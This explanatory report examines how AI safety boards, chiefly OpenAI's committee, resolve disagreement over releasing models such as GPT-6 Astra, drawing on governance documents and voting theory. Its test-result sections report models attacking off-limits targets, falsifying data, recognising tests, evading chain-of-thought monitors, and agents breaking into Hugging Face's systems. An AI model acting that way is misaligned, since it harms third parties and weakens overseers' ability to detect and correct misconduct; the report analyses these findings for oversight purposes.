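# How AI safety boards can resolve disagreement over whether to release a model

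## Which boards can stop an AI release, and what are they told to protect?

After an AI company trains a new model, somebody has to decide whether people outside the company may use it. In this release decision, the company can release the model, withhold it, or release it with conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attached conditions to GPT-6 Astra, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It released Astra broadly but at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, a plan that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had laid out two days earlier.

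A company's managers usually decide whether to release a model. Some companies have added a board or committee that reviews releases on safety grounds, and a few of these bodies can delay or refuse a release. They may be called safety committees, ethics boards or safety councils. "Safety board" here refers to all of them, whether they sit inside the company or are attached to it from outside. Each has a mandate, a written statement of what it must pursue or protect.

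A safety board can make two kinds of mistake. In a wrongful release, it releases a model that it would have held back if it had applied its mandate correctly. In a wrongful hold, it delays or refuses a model that it should have released under the mandate, and people go without the model's benefits. Two competent people can disagree about whether a decision was a mistake, because mandates tend to be short and general enough to support opposite conclusions about the same model.

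A surprising amount is public about OpenAI's safety board, because two state attorneys general negotiated over its powers and its chair has testified about it in court. But the public record still has large gaps, including on some questions where a divided board would need guidance.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its owners' returns. A release decision starts with the business's staff and can end with a committee of the Foundation's board.

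The internal steps come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, before the company's current structure existed. The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For these it sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which OpenAI promises stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

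Staff first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group weighs the test scores alongside all other available evidence, including how sound the tests were, and can ask for deeper research before it decides.

Staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains once they are in place. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it decides what counts as sufficient. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose either stronger ones or a more limited release.

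The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, so an evenly split group can still send leadership a single recommendation. The list of the group's duties has no provision for a minority opinion. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it.

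The Safety and Security Committee sits above management, and its powers have grown. OpenAI (2024) set it up as an advisory body that made recommendations to the full board and included the chief executive, Sam Altman. A few months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Management would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee would have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for the o1 model.

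The April 2025 framework differs slightly. It gives the committee "visibility" into the process and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but it gives the board the power to reverse a decision. In the summer of 2025, a committee member could not have learned from these two texts whether the committee could stop a launch on its own.

OpenAI has since added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California and European Union rules. It states that if residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model until further measures bring the risk down. It refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for who decides. It also gives a role to another board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. They oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but the text doesn't mention any power to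 halt a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### What California and Delaware secured

The clearest statement of the committee's powers is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). That year, OpenAI wanted to reorganise its for-profit arm into the present public benefit corporation. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware and active in California. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments. The memorandum lists the commitments made to California, and three of its clauses directly concern releases.

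Under clause 8, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission on "safety and security issues". They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's directors already owe their duties to the mission under clause 5.

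Under this rule, a director may not vote to release a model because a competitor is about to launch, if the only worry is lost revenue, or because a delay would upset investors. On a plain reading, the rule also covers the Foundation's interest in its own shares, since the Foundation is a stockholder too. This matters because the restructuring left the Foundation with about 26% of the business, then worth some $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the change, warned that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's judgments about releases.

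Clause 8 does not tell directors to minimise risk. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which announced a parallel set of conditions, describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology, so distribution is part of the mission as well as development. Suppose a model can find security flaws in hospital software. One director wants to release it quickly so that hospitals can repair their systems, and another wants to hold it back because criminals could use it to attack them. Both are arguing from the mission, so a rule that excludes commercial arguments leaves most of their disagreement unresolved.

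Under clause 9, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and keeps the powers that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written consent of 15 September 2024. These include overseeing safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". The clause also provides for a contract between the business and the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions relating to safety and security.

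Clause 11 gives the committee the most direct power. It can require measures to reduce risk, and can stop a release altogether, even if the model would be allowed out under the relevant risk thresholds. Delaware's conditions give it the same power. The thresholds therefore limit only management. A model might stay below every threshold for weapons and hacking and still worry a committee member for another reason. The *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, leaves out the risk that models manipulate people's opinions, which OpenAI handles separately, and none of its three tracked categories covers a chatbot that makes lonely users worse off. Clause 11 lets the committee hold a release over risks like these.

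Clauses 9 and 11 suggest opposite defaults, meaning the outcome that stands when no option gets enough votes. One clause gives the committee a right to approve releases, and the other gives it a power to halt them. If a committee of four splits two against two, a model that needs its approval is not released, but a model that goes out unless the committee halts it is released. The contract may well settle which default applies. The attorney general is entitled to a copy, but OpenAI has not made it public.

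### How far "safety and security" reaches

All three clauses depend on the phrase "safety and security", which the memorandum never defines in the ordinary way. Under clause 8, safety and security issues include "all actions and decisions" that committee members take in that role. Not For Private Gain read this as at least a partial definition. On that reading, the definition is circular, because the committee has power over safety and security, which includes whatever the committee does.

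Because of this loop, once the committee takes up a matter, it is hard for anyone in the business to argue that the matter is commercial and therefore exempt from the mission-only rule. For example, if the committee asks how a shopping assistant handles customers in distress, its decision on that question falls under clause 8.

But the loop doesn't help settle the earlier question of what the committee may take up. If members disagree about whether a subject falls within the committee's remit, nothing in the memorandum resolves the disagreement. The 2024 consent or the contract might, but neither is public. In a follow-up published in September, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Among other things, the group wanted to know whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. One could reasonably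 argue for either answer.

Kolter, the committee's chair, reads its remit broadly. In an Associated Press interview a few days after the agreements, he said the committee was not "just talking about existential concerns" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He said its subjects included AI agents that leak data by accident, the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and effects on users' mental health. It is not known whether the other members share this view, or would have to.

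The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and material amendments to the approval contract must be sent to the attorney general promptly. These requirements let at least one outside office track what the committee is allowed to do, but the memorandum gives that office no comparable right to see how the committee votes.

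### Who sits on OpenAI's committee, and what it has done

In September 2024 OpenAI named four members: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony Corporation. The committee still had four members when O'Brien wrote about it in November 2025.

OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano is joining its board and the committee. He will sit on the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. In that government job, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement names only Kolter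 and Christiano as committee members. If the other three are still members, the committee now has five and can no longer tie when everyone votes.

His appointment also bears on independence. The memorandum keeps the committee's chair off the company's board but lets the chair attend its meetings and receive the information its directors get. It also called for at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. When Not For Private Gain published its September review, nobody had filled that place, and Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who didn't sit on both boards. Christiano now appears to fill it. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that D'Angelo's company runs a platform that is a major OpenAI customer. Directors who sit on both boards must remember which duties apply in which meeting, and the memorandum requires annual training on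 this.

Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it had done so, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript as quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

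This is the best available evidence that the committee has an effect, but it is thin. The quoted testimony omits the names of the two models, the length of the delays, the committee's concerns, and whether its members agreed. Kolter spoke of requesting a delay, whereas the memorandum gives the committee power to require one. He may have been speaking politely, with both sides aware of that power. It may also be that management has never refused a request. The informal delays are perhaps more telling, since they suggest that a committee can slow a release considerably just by asking questions, without putting a disagreement to a vote.

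Even less is on record about the committee's role in the release of GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold, because of its hacking ability, so it was the kind of case the committee exists for. The company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It then announced, in *Path to Astra*, that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient for release. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch on 3 September, mentions the Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group. The two announcements also don't show who reached the conclusion, whether the committee had asked for the delay, or whether anyone objected. Under the 2024 arrangements, management briefs the committee on every major release, which Astra plainly was, so the omission does not show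 that the committee was uninvolved.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs inside the company or had played any part in the decisions that led to the break-in.

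The same group doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to reasonable staff and resources from the business at no charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. So the committee could probably get help if it pressed. But at the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A critic selected these quotations from the testimony, and OpenAI may provide support that it has not announced. Still, a committee that depends on management's staff for its evidence will find it harder to disagree with management.

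### How other companies divide the power

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust exerts influence mainly by electing directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its board members, a share designed to grow into a majority. The company's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, which is about as open to interpretation as OpenAI's mission. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, then share the decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. That version gives the trust no vote on a particular model.

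As of February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including one on AGI safety and one on responsibility. Microsoft's framework of the same month gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, who must openly judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, asks only whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

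These three policies named the people or councils who decide, but none specified how many votes a council needs to make a decision or what happens if it does not get them. Companies revise such policies often, so the details may have changed.

Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on its social networks. It has no say over the release of AI models, but it shows that a board attached to a technology company can work openly. Small panels decide cases by majority if they cannot reach consensus, and Meta has promised to carry out their rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The published decisions often explain what a minority of members thought, usually without naming them.

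*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, covers five choices in setting up such a board: its responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and the resources it needs. The paper gives options for each choice but doesn't recommend a combination, because a board that suits one company may fail in another.

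OpenAI's public documents show that the committee's decisions can bind the business, but not how the committee reaches them. The California memorandum, the Delaware announcement and the *Preparedness Framework* set no quorum or required majority for the committee, and they have no provision for recording a dissenting vote or opinion. They also leave unclear whether the full board of the Foundation could override the committee. The unpublished consent of 2024 may cover some of this. If it does not, the members would have to work out the rules during a dispute.

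### Why central banks and regulators are a useful comparison

Other institutions have had to turn broad goals into specific decisions for much longer. A legislature that does not want to set interest rates gives the job to a central bank, which gives it to a committee of experts. The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, but left the Fed to decide how much inflation is too much and what to do when the two goals conflict. Statutes similarly require independent regulators to protect the public interest or keep a product "safe", and a small group of commissioners or advisers has to decide what that means for a particular company or drug.

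Committees at central banks and regulators closely resemble AI safety boards in the ways that matter for handling disagreement. In each case, a higher authority gives a small group, chosen for its expertise, a power and a loosely defined goal. The members have to act on incomplete technical evidence, and financial interests often favor one side. Central banks and regulators have tried many ways of handling these difficulties. Many of them publish their votes and dissents, so researchers can study what happened, which isn't yet possible for AI safety boards.

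A monetary policy committee meets on a fixed calendar and can reverse itself a few weeks later if it has raised rates too far. A safety board may face a handful of contested releases in a year, and some are hard to reverse. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, for example, the company cannot make them give up their copies. Central banks also answer to a legislature, while a safety board usually answers to the company whose product it is judging, or to a parent body that owns shares in that company. A procedure that works for interest rates should therefore be reassessed before a safety board adopts it, especially if it relies on being able to correct a mistake at the next meeting.

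## What can members disagree about, and should they vote on each question separately?

Suppose two members of a safety board both think a new model has a 2% chance of leading to severe harm. One would accept a risk of up to 5% and votes to release it, while the other would accept no more than 1% and votes to hold it. More testing is unlikely to settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the model's risk. They need a ruling on how much risk the board's mandate allows.

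Suppose two members would both accept a risk of up to 1%, but one estimates the risk at 0.5% and the other at 3%. The first votes to release the model and the second votes to hold it. A ruling on the standard wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on it. They need evidence about the risk, and a test that both accept in advance could bring their estimates closer.

The vote is one to one in both cases, so a chair can't tell from the tally alone which remedy to try. It helps to ask each member for an estimate and a limit. These figures can also show when members who agree about one model would disagree about another. A member with an estimate of 0.5% and a limit of 1% will vote to release, and so will a member with an estimate of 3% and a limit of 5%, but if both estimate 2% for another model, only the second will vote to release it. Few people could defend such exact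 figures for an event that has never happened, but rough ranges are usually enough to locate the disagreement.

Members can disagree about five questions: what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, how much risk is acceptable, which harms and benefits the board's mandate covers, and who must prove what when the evidence is incomplete. An estimate of risk depends on the first two. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised all five. OpenAI has not disclosed how its committee's members assessed Astra or whether they disagreed, so the opposing views below are ones a reasonable member could defend, not reports of what anyone thought.

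### What can the model do?

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Hardened systems have extra defenses against attack. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests, OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded against the official release 12 hours later. Within another 12 hours, it found a way to gain extra privileges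 on the operating system.

Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier.

A member could fairly say that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and that Irregular's result points to the lower threshold, High. Another could reply that tests show only the least a model can do, because attackers may have more time or better tools. OpenAI took the more cautious view and classified Astra as Critical.

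More evidence can settle some disputes of this kind. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it may have memorized some of the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol, so a member who had attributed the first score to memorization would have good reason to reconsider.

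### How well do the safeguards work?

OpenAI named two pathways to severe cyber harm. In one, malicious users get Astra to help them attack critical systems. In the other, Astra takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. The evidence on the two pathways differs enough that a board member could be satisfied about one and worried about the other.

On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. That test didn't include the monitors and account checks that OpenAI uses in its products. Four private companies attacked the full set of safeguards, and none found a trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches did find new tricks for getting help with attacks, and the company then added protections against them. One member could conclude from this that the process works, while another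 could expect attackers to find the next trick before OpenAI does.

Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests for unauthorised action. In one, OpenAI placed off-limits targets around some very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would cheat by attacking them. Sol attacked them in about 55% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73.

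Outside testers were more guarded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. A member could conclude that clear instructions nearly solve the problem, or that users who write careless instructions face a failure rate of about 12%. The institute also noted that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and it couldn't yet tell how much this had affected the results.

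Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning often identified the situation as a test, in about half of samples at the highest effort setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend).

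OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. Monitors look for misconduct partly in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the tension between better alignment and weaker monitoring as central to the release.

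OpenAI answered that alignment is the main protection and monitoring is a second layer. A member who accepted this could vote to release, since the main protection had improved. A more sceptical member could point out that the two results are connected, because OpenAI identified misbehavior in the coding simulation by judging the chain of thought. A model that reveals less there may look better behaved than it is. However, Astra's advantage over Sol was just as large in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. OpenAI also used the off-limits targets, which it called honeypots, to measure both what the models did and what they wrote.

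These results leave a real disagreement about the second pathway, and more testing could narrow it, especially tests that a model can't easily recognise.

### How much residual risk is acceptable?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets no maximum probability for such harm and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, called this standard "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, because the same words would fit any level of dangerous capability. One board member could accept up to a 5% chance of severe harm and another only 1%, and both could say they were applying the standard.

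Even a numerical limit on risk would need explanation. If a company makes ten releases a year and each carries an independent 1% risk of severe harm, the chance of at least one such event that year is about 10%, and at 5% per release it is about 40%. Members who consider one release at a time may therefore accept a limit that they would reject if they considered the whole year.

Members also have to agree on what to measure the risk against. One might count all the danger that Astra poses, and another only what it adds to the danger from existing models, so their risk estimates could differ greatly even if they agreed on every test result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must take into account the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully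 increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Competition can support a broader argument against holding back. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. A board member who accepts this reasoning will tolerate more risk from the company's own model than one who thinks the board should answer only for what the company does.

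For Critical models, the framework's standard was also unfinished. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described stricter rules for isolating and monitoring its models, and said that the company needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. A strict member could argue that all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had written the missing standard. A more lenient one could answer that the stricter rules were the standard, since the framework does not prescribe a form for it. Further tests of Astra wouldn't settle this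 disagreement, so somebody has to interpret the rule.

### Which harms and benefits does the mandate cover?

Most harms from AI fall far below the framework's definition of severe harm. But Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter, the committee's chair, has said its work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Suppose Astra made online fraud easier and cost the public a billion dollars. A member who applied the framework's definition would leave that loss out, while one who took Kolter's view would include it. The two could therefore vote differently even if they agreed about the size of the loss.

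Benefits raise the same problem. Security teams often need to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and an attacker can use the same skill. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for vetted defenders. A hospital outside the program therefore loses most of this help. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

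One member could count the hospital's loss as a harm to safety, because criminals may exploit flaws the hospital failed to find. Another could say that the board's job is to prevent harm from the model, and that managers can be trusted to argue for its benefits. Benefits have only a small role in the framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group should try to keep its recommendations "targeted and non-disruptive".

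Conditions on a release can make this disagreement less important. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak program got Astra first, and paying customers were due to get it within days. A member worried about attackers and one worried about defenders could both support that order, though a few days leaves little time to learn from the first group.

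### Who must prove what?

Members can agree on every number and still disagree about the decision if they disagree about who must prove their case. Suppose they all accept a limit of 1% and agree that the risk is probably about 0.8%, but could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4%. The board should hold the model if the company must show that the risk is below the limit, but release it if those who object must show that the risk is above it.

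When OpenAI first tested Astra's hacking ability, it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It tightened its controls and paused work that didn't meet them, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. On paper, the company also bears the burden of proof at release, because the Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" in the safeguards before it recommends going ahead, but the framework doesn't define how confident.

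Statistics can make the word more precise. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 clean runs support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs of a version of Apollo's research task that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, which puts its failure rate below about 0.015%. That limit applies only to that task, and only if Astra behaves the same way outside a test. A board that wants this sort of proof should say so early, because developers need time to run enough tests.

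OpenAI has since argued for a heavier burden on developers during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said matching those industries' rigor would be difficult.

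### When majorities contradict each other

Since each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy, a board might vote on each question separately and use the answers to decide whether to release the model. But the majority answers can together lead to a decision that most members think is wrong.

Take the two pathways that OpenAI named, and suppose that a board may release a model only if misuse is covered and unauthorised model action is contained. Three members vote as follows:

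| | Is misuse covered? | Is model action contained? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has applied the rule correctly. But a majority thinks misuse is covered, a majority thinks model action is contained, and a majority opposes release.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem in courts, including in *The One and the Many* (1993). A well-known example is the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante's murder conviction could be overturned if his confession was coerced and its use at trial was not harmless. Five of the nine justices thought the confession was coerced, and five thought its use was not harmless, but only four believed both. If each justice had voted only on the outcome, they would have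 upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's view on that point and cast the fifth vote to overturn the conviction.

The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reaches decisions by giving reasons. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), he and Christian List proved that no method of counting votes can fully avoid it while meeting three conditions. The method must work for any consistent views the members might hold, give every member equal weight, and treat all questions alike, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question. When the questions include two independent claims and the claim that both are true, no such method always gives the group complete and consistent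 answers.

The votes in the table show why. If all members and all questions count equally, whether the board adopts a claim can depend only on how many members support it. If two supporters are enough, the board adopts "misuse is covered", "model action is contained" and "at least one of these is false", which can't all be true. If two are too few, the board rejects "misuse is covered" and must adopt its opposite, which has one supporter. One supporter must then be enough for any claim, so the board must also adopt "both are true", which contradicts its rejection of "misuse is covered".

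Votes on figures can have the same problem. Suppose Member A puts the risk at 4% and would accept up to 2%, Member B puts it at 1% and would accept up to 0.5%, and Member C puts it at 1% and would accept up to 5%. Members A and B would hold the model. But if the board adopts the middle estimate, 1%, and the middle limit, 2%, it will release the model. Separate rulings on the facts and the standard help a board find where its members disagree, but combining those rulings can produce a decision that most members oppose.

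A board can avoid this conflict only by giving up at least one of List and Pettit's conditions. It could let its chair decide, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does when needed, but then members' votes no longer count equally. It could require more than a simple majority and leave some questions unanswered, but then it needs a default. Discussion might also bring members' views close enough together that the conflict doesn't arise. Otherwise, the board has to choose whether to base its decision on the votes on the separate questions (the premises) or the vote on release (the conclusion).

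### Should the premises or the conclusion decide?

When a model must meet several safety requirements and each vote is decided by simple majority, voting on each requirement separately makes release at least as likely as voting directly on release. Members who support release must believe the model meets every requirement, so if they form a majority, each requirement will pass too. As the example shows, every requirement can also pass when a direct vote would have blocked release.

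The gap grows as a board adds requirements. Astra also reached OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk, so a board might reasonably add a third question about biological misuse. If each of three members rejected a different safeguard, every safeguard would pass by two votes to one. A board that followed those votes would release a model that all three members wanted to hold.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that three members judge each safeguard independently and are right 80% of the time. Simple probability gives the following error rates:

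| What is true | Wrong decision | If premises decide | If conclusion decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards work | Wrongful hold | 20% | 30% |
| Only one works | Wrongful release | 9% | 7% |
| Neither works | Wrongful release | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz made this sort of comparison in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006) and found that voting on the premises is usually, but not always, more accurate. That result treats all errors as equally bad, which a safety board may not want to do. If the board is as likely to face a model with two working safeguards as a model with one, the direct vote on release does better whenever a wrongful release is more than four times as bad as a wrongful hold. Given how the framework defines severe harm, a ratio well above four is easy to defend. The threshold of four is only rough, however, because real members read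 the same staff reports and tend to make the same mistakes.

The direct vote also gives members less reason to misreport their views. In the example, Member B thinks misuse is covered but wants to hold the model because of the other pathway. If votes on the premises decide the release, Member B can get that result by voting "no" on misuse as well. The board then records a false finding, and staff may spend weeks repairing a safeguard that most members trust. Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007) that members who care only about the outcome can gain by misreporting their views when the board decides by voting on the premises, but not when it votes directly on the conclusion.

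But staff learn very little about what to fix from a vote to hold alone. For most safety boards, a sensible compromise is to let the vote on release decide and also ask members for their answers on each safeguard. In the example, those answers would show that staff need to satisfy only one of the two objectors. If better misuse safeguards persuade Member C, the board can release the model by two votes to one.

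### Who writes the questions?

If votes on the premises decide the outcome, the person who drafts the premises has a good deal of power, because they can choose the result without changing anyone's mind. The same three members would release the model if they voted on each pathway separately, but hold it if they voted on the single question of whether the safeguards cover both pathways.

Voting on each question separately can also hide the total risk. Suppose every member would accept a 1% risk overall and believes that each of two pathways carries a 0.7% risk. If the board asks whether each pathway is below the limit, both pass unanimously. But the combined risk is about 1.4%, so every member should vote to hold the release. Whoever drafts the questions would need to divide the limit between the pathways or ask about the total.

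A question's wording can also shift the burden of proof. A member who finds the evidence inconclusive will answer "no" both when asked whether the safeguards are sufficient and when asked whether anyone has shown them to be insufficient. The first "no" counts against release, and the second counts for it.

At OpenAI, staff draw up the list of dangers in the Safeguards Report. They are well placed to do this, but a board that votes only on the items in that list lets the company choose which questions it considers. The board can guard against this by agreeing on the questions before the test results arrive and by allowing any member to add one. It can also vote directly on release, so that members can take account of a danger the staff left out.

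The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, consults panels of outside experts, whose votes are not binding. Until 2010, a panel reviewing a new device voted once, on whether to recommend approving it, approving it with conditions, or rejecting it. The FDA then split that vote into three, and members now usually vote separately on whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients it is meant for.

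In October 2014, an FDA advisory panel voted on three questions about the Watchman, a heart implant meant to prevent strokes. It voted 12 to 0 that the device was safe and 7 to 6 that its effectiveness had not been shown, with the chair breaking a tie. It then voted 6 to 5, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. A member could hold all three views, for instance by thinking that weak evidence of a benefit is good enough for patients who can't safely take blood thinners for long. But the votes didn't give the FDA a clear recommendation, so the agency had to decide how to act on them. In 2015 it approved the implant for a limited group of patients. A safety board with the final say has no agency to interpret its votes, so it needs to settle in advance which vote decides whether a model is released.

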